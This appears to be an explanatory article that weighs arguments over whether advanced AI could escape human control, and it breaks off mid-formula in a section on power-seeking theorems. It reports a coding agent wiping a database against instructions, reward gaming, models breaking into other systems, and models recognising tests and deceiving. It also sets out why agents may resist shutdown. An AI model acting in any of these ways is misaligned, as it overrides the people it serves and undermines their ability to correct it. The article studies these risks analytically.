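# Whether advanced AI could become uncontrollable, and what limits its training data, inputs and outputs impose

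## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) models write software, solve hard mathematics problems and operate other computer programs, increasingly with little supervision. Researchers disagree about whether people will keep control of such models as they improve. Some think advanced models could become general intelligences, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and that nobody could then direct or stop them. Definitions differ, and some researchers reject the concept. Others reply that a model can only do what its training data, its inputs and its connections to the world allow, and that people decide all three. The two sides agree on most of the basic facts, including how these models work.

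### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights in stages; nobody writes them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes these stages.

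The longest stage is pre-training. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

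Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores can come from human raters or from a verifier, a procedure that checks answers automatically, such as a software test. "Training data" therefore includes text generated by other models and the model's own scored attempts, as well as human writing. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

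In use, a finished model computes

p(output | context, weights)

which reads "the probability of each possible output, given the context and the weights". The context is all the input the model has before it: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any attached documents, the conversation so far. A long answer is a chain of such calculations. With c for the context, w for the weights and y₁, y₂ and so on for successive words,

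p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | c, w) = p(y₁ | c, w) × p(y₂ | c, y₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, w)

Software draws the first word at random according to its probability, adds it to the input, and runs the calculation again, so each word the model produces helps determine the next. Reasoning models make heavy use of this by writing pages of intermediate steps before they answer.

The weights w normally stay fixed however many questions the model answers, and change only when the developer trains it again. A model can still do a task that is new to it if the context contains instructions or examples, which researchers call in-context learning. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gives the example of models that could competently use entirely new tools once someone supplied written instructions. What the model picked up is lost when the session ends,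 unless software has saved it and feeds it back in later.

The model's output so far is only text, which affects the world through an output channel. This may be a screen that someone reads, a software command or a payment. Developers build agents by running a model in a loop. The model produces a command, the surrounding software (the "scaffold") executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces the next command, continuing towards a goal. The scaffold changes the context c without changing the weights. The context now includes the consequences of the model's earlier actions and perhaps web pages that nobody at the developer has read.

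### What counts as losing control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot that gets around a rule to human extinction. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date". Three attempts to define it stand out.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording for emergency planning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of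 control. For it, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. They sorted these into the three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Definition | Severity | Duration | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
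| Bengio and colleagues | No stated minimum | Long or permanent, by implication | Only at extreme cost, or never |
| EU Code of Practice | No stated minimum | No stated minimum | Left open |
| Stix and colleagues: Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | Short | Yes, fairly easily |
| Stix and colleagues: Bounded | Great damage or suffering | Until costly containment succeeds | Yes, with difficulty |
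| Stix and colleagues: Strict | Maximal, such as human extinction | Permanent | No |

The differences affect which incidents count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU Code, but it does not under the International AI Safety Report, because people stayed in charge of the agent. They also complained that the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" in the report's 2025 edition left it unclear whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

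Apollo's three degrees of loss of control are more useful for describing scenarios than for measuring them. Stix and colleagues lacked data, so they used the same dollar estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence. As a result, readers cannot use their chart to tell a brief disaster from a mild but permanent one.

The argument over limits is about loss of control in the narrow sense, where an AI system operates outside anyone's effective control and control is very hard or impossible to regain. The wiped database may be evidence about how that could happen, but it is not an example of it.

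People could lose control of AI because a system takes it or because they hand it over. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls these active and passive loss of control, terms it takes from the International AI Safety Report. In the active kind, a system gets around human oversight or resists it. In the passive kind, organisations delegate more and more decisions to AI, because their competitors do or because they trust it, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Apollo Research draws a similar line between people granting systems dangerous levels of access and systems widening their own access, and expects the two to mix in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes another possibility, in which people give up control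 in one step by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if the food supply is disrupted badly enough. The definition is so wide that, as they accept, loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. That makes it little use for deciding whether a model could escape its limits. But it does expose a gap in accounts that focus on AI takeover, which overlook that limits on a model protect nobody if people keep loosening them.

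Control also differs from alignment. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but people might also control a misaligned one with strong enough safety measures. Defenders of the limits argument rely on this second possibility. They can accept that a model might have bad goals and still maintain that it could do little to achieve them.

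### The limits argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training fixes a model's weights, and people choose the training data and how to score the model's attempts.
2. In use the weights stay the same, so each output depends only on the weights and the context, apart from the random draw.
3. An output affects nothing until a channel carries it into the world, and people build the channels and grant the permissions.
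4. Therefore training data, inputs and output channels together determine what a model does.
5. People who set these three can foresee the resulting behaviour well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and can correct it by changing one of the three.
6. Therefore models stay under human control.

The fourth step is the weak claim that data, inputs and output channels determine behaviour. Everyone accepts this claim and the formula above, including researchers who expect catastrophe. The fifth step is the strong claim that behaviour therefore stays within what people can foresee and correct. The dispute is only about whether the strong claim is true.

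Even if an AI's training data and inputs determine its behavior, it does not follow that people can control it. Every move of a chess program follows from its code and the position on the board, yet its programmers cannot predict its moves (if they could, they would play as well as it does). They are in no danger of losing control of it, because it can only output legal chess moves and they can switch it off. The argument that such limits keep an AI controllable is most convincing in cases like this, where the outputs are too restricted to do harm. An agent with a command line, an internet connection and permission to spend money can do much of what a remote employee can do.

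Prediction can also fail at the training stage. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had fully determined this behaviour, but a developer looking only at the agent's training record would not have foreseen it. The mistake was nevertheless easy to spot and fix. The strong claim therefore has two parts, foreseeing mistakes and correcting them, and the experiment is evidence against only the first. Loss of control depends on the second, on whether people will still be able to correct a system that is far more capable, acts faster than they can follow, and might do better at its task by hiding what it does.

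Some writers accept the weak claim but doubt the strong one. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington policy institute, describes models as "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes", which do what developers and deployers tell them to do. It then concedes that developers often fail to say what they mean. Its example is an agent trained to collect points in a computer boat race, which learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing. The commentary accepts that the same kind of error could be catastrophic in a far more capable system. It was reassuring mainly because it judged such systems remote and the AI agents of July 2025 too unreliable to do research. That judgement has held up poorly, though the point about instructions still applies.

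In a 2023 paper, the UK government described an "ongoing debate" over whether models perform well through general reasoning or through memorisation and simple rules of thumb. As evidence of reasoning, it cited PaLM, a Google model that could explain new jokes. As evidence of memorisation, it cited models that did worse when someone reworded a question so that it differed from the text in their training data, or that solved a problem with a shortcut that would fail on similar ones. Some experts thought frontier AI's limitations would permanently hold it back in certain applications, and some thought parts of the risk were overstated. The paper's description of agents getting stuck in loops reflects the systems of 2023, but the debate still bears directly on step 5. If a model mostly recombines what it has memorised, anyone who knows the training data knows roughly what the model can do. If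 it reasons in general ways, the data still determine its behaviour but are a much weaker guide to the limits of its abilities.

### The debate in autumn 2026

Researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warn that a capable enough system with slightly wrong goals could come to resist correction. Defenders of the limits argument hold that models stay within bounds that people set. They include Mueller, who argues from theory, and a group at Bath and Darmstadt, who argue from experiments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expect institutions to keep AI under control as they have earlier technologies. Chin and colleagues focus on what people lose through disruption and dependence, whether or not AI takes over. Others, such as the technology journalist Carl Franzen in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), expect worse harm from people who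 use AI to oppress and kill others than from AI itself. Some think the evidence is too thin to settle much. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence that doesn't quantify the risk.

The argument became front-page news in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced his resignation and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10%, as Franzen recounts. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to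 humanity*, a report for the Associated Press, discussed these warnings alongside that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Some observers replied that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Veiga wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears of catastrophe are, and found no accepted estimate of timing or consensus on likelihood.

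Policy institutes also took up the question. The 2025 Brookings commentary advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent problems. In September 2026, for *Is the AI existential threat real*, Brookings asked scholars from across its programmes to address the risks and the regulation they call for. Its podcast that month, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, also discussed the older worry that fears about human survival were crowding out more immediate threats.

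## Theoretical arguments that models stay within limits

Defenders of the limits argument need to support its fifth step, that people can foresee and correct what a model does. Some look for that support in the nature of intelligence and machines, others in information theory or the mathematics of neural networks.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a public policy professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has studied information technology for four decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), he calls AGI an unscientific myth built on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can be general without limit, that machines have their own goals and desires, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited physical power. The argument dates back to a May 2024 white paper, which the Internet Governance Project introduced in *Did AGI Write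 This Paper* (2024).

Mueller points out that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. Some mean AI that matches human intelligence and others mean AI that surpasses it, and both meanings depend on what "human intelligence" is. This is a fair objection to forecasts of AGI, which nobody can check without a definition, but a much weaker response to the fear of losing control. A system with limited intelligence might still become uncontrollable if it were better than the people guarding it at a few things, such as breaking into computers and hiding the traces. Mueller also appeals to physics, which limits how big a machine can be and how much it can compute. But people are physical too, so the laws of physics allow at least human intelligence, and nothing in them limits intelligence to that level.

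In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues against the generality of language models. She describes models that do very well on some problems but fail on similar ones, and she thinks this arguably comes from how they learn. People seek out information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, whereas a language model passively predicts the next token. Mitchell cites the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence.

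"Language alone" describes today's frontier models poorly, because reinforcement learning adjusts them according to how their own attempts turn out, and agents act and then see the results. This makes them much less passive, although it doesn't give them bodies or make them care about anything. If their abilities really are this uneven, their behaviour is also harder to foresee, which weakens the argument that they will stay within limits. Mitchell gives the example of a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting whether the photograph contained a ruler, since doctors tend to measure malignant lesions. The people who trained the network had chosen every photograph, but at first they didn't notice that it was relying on the rulers.

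The second fallacy Mueller identifies is anthropomorphism. He argues that AI has no desires, and that when it seems to disregard instructions, the instructions were inconsistent. His example, which Brookings also used, is the boat-racing agent that circled for points.

A system can pursue a goal without having desires. In the sense that matters for control, it pursues a goal if it adjusts what it does to the circumstances so that a particular result keeps coming about. A chess program answers each move with whatever now leads to a win, and nobody supposes that it wants to win. The boat agent pursued a goal in this sense, but it was the wrong one. A system could also preserve itself without fearing death if staying switched on helped with whatever goal its training produced. Mueller accepts part of this argument. He holds that people always direct or train AI towards a goal, according to *The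 AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, his university's account of the paper in Neuroscience News.

So he needs another reason to be calm about wrong goals, and he argues that "if the machine is doing something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it". He compares misaligned AI to regulated industries, where clever people find ways to follow the rules and still do harm, but says machines differ because people can reprogram them. Reprogramming a model means training it again and then testing whether that worked. This is easy for a boat in a video game, but in general people have to notice the fault and still control the system when they do. The comparison with industry isn't very reassuring about noticing faults, since companies that game the rules also hide it, and regulators often find out late.

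The third fallacy is omnipotence. Mueller argues that to get beyond human control, an AI would need robots to do its bidding and the power and infrastructure to maintain itself, which a data centre alone can't supply. He is right that intelligence doesn't bring unlimited power, but loss of control requires only that regaining control be impossible or ruinously expensive. A computer virus that has spread widely is hard to get rid of, even though it has no body. A system with an internet connection could also pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. It would still need electricity and chips, which gives whoever runs the data centre leverage as long as they know there is something to switch off.

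Mueller prefers separate rules for separate uses, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing AI in medicine and copyright law dealing with scraped data. This approach suits products better than models, because the same model can answer a patient's questions and operate a company's servers. But he also warns that fear of AGI promotes sweeping and potentially authoritarian controls over all information technology. Such controls would do harm even if he is wrong about the risk.

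### Whether processing can add information

Information theory seems to offer a much more rigorous limit. Let X be whatever part of the world a model is supposed to know about, Y its training data, and Z anything that a computer works out from Y, such as the model's weights or its answers. The mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is the number of bits by which Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average of log₂ 1/p(x) over its possible values, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The data-processing inequality states that

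I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

whenever Z comes from Y alone. The proof is to count the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Z adds no information about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so the inequality follows. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and writes down six of the results, the notes carry six bits about the tosses, and no amount of computing will recover the other four results.

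This reasoning implies that a model can never contain more information about the world than its training data does, and that text one model writes to train the next adds no information. By the same reasoning, the randomness in such text doesn't help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it comes from a pseudorandom number generator, which is a deterministic program.

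The inequality is a theorem, so no model can work out the combination of a safe from data that has no bearing on it. But the theorem covers only what is derived from Y, and an agent that searches the web or runs a test receives new information about X. The bound then applies to the training data plus everything the agent observes, much of which nobody chose in advance.

A limit on information also does not limit ability. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so by Shannon's measure, anyone who knows the rules already has all the information there is about good play. Beginners still lose because they can't compute the consequences of the rules. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, added no information in this sense, though its weights take up megabytes. Shannon's measure doesn't capture the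 difference in ability between AlphaZero and a beginner who has read the rules, because it sets no limit on the time available for computation.

Finzi and colleagues define a measure for readers with limited computing power. Among all programs that finish within T steps, it picks out the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average number of further bits needed to record the data, using the program's predictions as a code. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. It represents the structure that a reader with that much computing power can find. The further bits are what still looks random to that reader, called the time-bounded entropy. Alternating zeros and ones have very little of either. Coin tosses have plenty of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

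Computation can increase both quantities. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy stays at k, but Finzi and colleagues proved that the time-bounded entropy is almost n, so the generator has created information, although of a useless kind.

To look for useful structure, the researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that update together by a fixed rule, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn from one rule and made no progress with another. With the third, rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they extracted more structure. The programs that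 generate the three sets of data are almost identical in size, so a program's size is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

An experiment with chess games bears more directly on what people can foresee. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the moves after it. Models that saw the final position first had to work out how the game had got there, which was harder, and given enough computing power they learned more structure. After some further training, they matched the other models at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. The two datasets are equivalent under Shannon's information theory. Somebody who had read every game would have had no obvious way to predict the difference.

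*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same idea to models that write their own training problems, and concludes that the problems teach something only if they are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies it to physics, arguing that running a simulation turns structure implicit in the equations into a form a limited learner can use.

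Finzi and colleagues estimate that the size of the dataset still limits how much structure a model can extract once computing power is plentiful. They also stress that extracting more structure does not guarantee better performance on any particular new task. They could prove only that epiplexity, their measure of this structure, can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. The case for rich structure therefore rests on measurements, many of them on small models. But they are answering a claim of impossibility, which a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute.

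### How much a transformer can compute

If a model's ability depends on computation, a limit on its computation might constrain it even where a limit on its information doesn't. Nearly all language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer processes all parts of the input at once, but the layers run one after another. So a transformer that must answer immediately can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps.

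Theorists have shown that a transformer answering at once can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using a reasonable number of simple gates (and, or, not, and majority vote). Some problems seem to need more, such as working out from a list of one-way flights whether a traveller can get from Lisbon to Perth. The longer the list, the longer the chain of connections a solver may have to follow. This problem almost certainly lies outside TC⁰, but proving that would also prove that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, which nobody has done.

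This was a popular reason to think that language models' abilities were tightly limited. Then Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed what a transformer can compute when it may write intermediate steps before answering, using the text it has written so far as working memory. In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the symbol written and the direction moved in one step. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the past moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks back to find the symbol last written there.

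What the transformer can solve depends on how many steps it may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, bring the results up to date:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
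| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can solve |

With about n² intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve the flight problem. Some of these proofs use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Kolaitis and Sengupta include a 2026 result that establishes the last row for ordinary attention.

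So the fixed number of layers restricts each token and not the whole answer, and developers can relax the restriction by letting the model write for longer, as reasoning models routinely do. The theorems show that weights exist that would solve the problems in the table, but not that training finds them. Real context windows are also finite, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be intractable in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider relating the formal results to trained models still a central challenge for the field.

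If long chains of reasoning have to pass through written text, people overseeing a model can read that text. But the mathematics doesn't require it to be plain English, and the tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof are bookkeeping that a human reader would struggle to follow.

### Whether imitation stops at the human level

Many people find a simpler argument more persuasive than any theorem: language models learn to imitate human writing, so they can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

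Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever wrote the list could start with 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to work out the factors from 8,633. With large enough primes, no human could do this. Training still rewards any progress towards it, even after the model reaches the writer's level.

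Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of this. They generated sequences from a table that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probability of each symbol coming next. The model saw the table with parts missing, and then a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, and its final error rate showed that it had learned to. The program that generated the training data did not use this procedure, because it only had to look up probabilities and blank out some of them.

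The argument refutes the claim that training on human text limits a model to human ability, but it doesn't establish that any real model will exceed that ability. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators*, one sceptic objected that there was no reason to think current architectures, at any realistic size, could ever predict that well. The sceptic is surely right about some tasks. When Finzi and colleagues hid part of the starting row of a chaotic cellular automaton, the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Factoring large numbers is probably infeasible in the same way. But many useful predictions are feasible even though people can't make them, and we can't tell much from theory about how many of these a given model will learn.

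Another commenter defended LeCun's argument about errors. A model that writes at length is continuing its own text, which differs slightly from the human text it learned from, and each mistake takes it further from that text. If every token had an independent chance e of ruining the answer, the chance of getting through n tokens would be (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand tokens and under 1% for five thousand. The commenter thought this was crucial for safety, because a model that needs people to correct its mistakes can't escape their control on its own. Someone else asked whether the model needed people or only some contact with the outside world. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but an agent that runs its code and reads the error message often does.

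Another sceptical argument is roughly right for a model that has only been pre-trained. Even a superhuman predictor of human text would still produce text like a human's, so a brilliant plan for taking over the world would count as a prediction error, since nobody in the training data wrote one. But reinforcement learning starts from all the abilities that prediction has built up and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have written it. The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar distinction between the task and the system. People also predict what they will sense next, but few would accept that as a full description of a person.

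### Slow learning and frozen weights

Nobody disputes that models need far more data than people do to become competent, or that their weights don't change while they are in use. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, published in September 2026 by an OpenAI researcher who works on training models with less data, discusses both limits and concedes that the critics "do have a point here." The researcher had expected language models to become a bounded, unthreatening technology, as earlier AI techniques had. He or she suggests that intelligence could be defined as how efficiently a system turns experience into competence, and models lag far behind people by that definition. Models are also "literally frozen in deployment" and learn only superficially afterwards, according to the statement, and their high benchmark scores may partly reflect how bad people are at devising tests that resemble the novelty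 of the real world.

The author nevertheless denies that these limits do much to reduce the risk, arguing that they do not imply that models' "ability to steer the world" will stop growing rapidly. This reasoning is sound, because an inefficient learner can still become very able. A chess student who needs a thousand times as much practice as a classmate, but gets a million times as much, may well become the stronger player. Inefficiency matters most where experience is scarce or slow to collect, and least where a computer can generate and score millions of attempts.

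Frozen weights help people keep control in one respect, because the model they tested last month has the same weights today. They don't stop progress from one model to the next, since the developer can train a successor on whatever the last one got wrong. The statement suggests that models will increasingly help train successors. Models can already try a very wide range of approaches at small scale, analyse enormous amounts of data, and do advanced mathematics on problems that come up in training.

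This part of the case is a forecast, and the author acknowledges that it is uncertain. Models have sped up coding dramatically, but researchers still have to design and interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale up, and wait for large training runs to finish. The author concedes that none of these bottlenecks yet shows a clear trend to extrapolate, and that improvements to current methods may bring diminishing returns. If the bottlenecks persist, models' need for data could slow progress considerably, giving people more time to learn how to correct the models.

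## Theoretical arguments that control would fail

To foresee and correct what models do, people must be able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Some researchers have tried to prove that this is impossible. Others argue that capable systems would tend to resist correction whatever their goals, which would be a problem even if people foresaw it.

### Checking every program for harm

Some programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine which, for every program and every input. Suppose a procedure called Halt could. Someone could then write a program that runs Halt on its own code, then loops for ever if Halt returns "stops" and stops if Halt returns "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so Halt can't exist.

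Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turned this result into an argument about dangerous AI, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. It runs:

1. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
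3. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. So applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

A guard that lets a system act exactly when acting is harmless would need Harm, so that guard can't exist either. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Without this assumption, a guard might have to deal with only a few simple programs.

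The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no guard can judge every program, always reach a verdict and never make a mistake. It doesn't rule out a guard that can also answer "not sure" and blocks whatever it isn't sure about. Such a guard would refuse to run HaltHarm because the code contains a harmful routine. It would sometimes be wrong, since some versions of HaltHarm would have looped for ever without hurting anyone, but those versions would have been no use to anyone either. The larger problem is that the guard might also block most of what makes an advanced system useful.

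People can also settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the simple machines that write the most marks on a blank tape before they stop. No procedure can identify them in general. The record for machines with five working states was 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, set in 1989, but about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine beats the 1989 record.

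Engineers likewise prove that restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling programs, meet their specifications. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but people could still restrict its output channels. A payment program that blocks any transfer above $100 is simple enough to verify, however complicated the AI requesting the transfers is. The proof would cover the size of each payment but not what the money buys.

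The theorem applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people open apps all day and are right not to worry. The researchers doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able to do, not from the theorem.

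Today's language models do a fixed amount of calculation per token, and software can cap the number of tokens, so anyone with the weights, the context and the random draws can find out what a model will output by running it. There are two larger obstacles to control, both unrelated to Turing's proof about halting: nobody knows in advance every context that an agent will meet, and whether an output does harm depends on how the world responds to it.

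### Whether tests can reveal a goal

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by testing. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that testing can never show that a model is aligned. He starts from the number of situations a model could face. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any set of tests covers almost none of them. Some of the most important situations, such as a model really controlling critical infrastructure, are also impossible to test safely.

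He then compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell people the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both rules predict the same behaviour until that moment, so no test before then could have distinguished them. That date has passed, but the argument works with any future date. For every aligned goal, infinitely many misaligned goals of this kind fit the same test results.

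The same is true of everything people have learned from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with emeralds: every green emerald seen so far also fits the theory that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Similarly, a bridge that has carried every lorry so far fits the theory that it will carry lorries until a certain date and then collapse. Engineers rightly ignore this theory because they know how steel fails, and its failure doesn't depend on the calendar. A theory can fit all the evidence and still be very improbable. Arvan's argument shows that infinitely many misaligned goals are possible, but it is very weak evidence about how likely any of them is.

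This reply works better for bridges than for models. Engineers understand steel far better than anyone understands a large neural network, and a rule that applies "until I gain power" is less arbitrary than one that applies "until Tuesday". A system with a bad goal that could tell it was being tested would also have a reason to behave well during the test, whereas steel performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. Arvan says that models do recognise tests and deceive. If so, a model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than a bridge's record, though experiments are needed to find out how much weaker.

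His argument has a gap when he extends it to research on the inside of models. If two models behave identically in every test but would behave differently after some date, given the same contexts, then their weights must differ. Developers have all of the weights, not just a small sample. So the evidence that would distinguish the two rules exists, but nobody can yet read it well enough. That could remain true for a long time, but it doesn't prove that telling the rules apart is impossible.

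Arvan also does not claim that control must fail. He thinks people can get adequate behaviour from models the way they get it from each other, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Nobody can verify a bank clerk's goals either, so banks use audits and locks. These work because the bank and the police together are more powerful than any clerk, but AI might not stay less powerful than the people and institutions policing it.

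### Why many goals could lead to the same behaviour

A system might resist control even if its final goal has nothing to do with power. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. An agent that is switched off can't make coffee, cure a disease or calculate the digits of π. If someone changes its goal, it will do less to achieve its current one, and it can usually do more with extra money and computing power. They concluded that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't require machines to have desires, which Mueller denies they have.

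Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing an action at each step, and its reward depends on the state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They asked what optimal policies have in common when the rewards could be almost anything.

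Suppose an agent can end up in four states, one reached by shutting down and the other three by staying on. Only the reward in its final state matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four. With a thousand end states, only one of which is reached by shutting down, staying on is best 999 times in a thousand.

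The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the 10 in 6 of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. The same count holds for any other list of four rewards with a single highest value, and this is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour staying on. They give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. If going left means immediate death and going right keeps thousands of other endings available, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make going right the best choice, although few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

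They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

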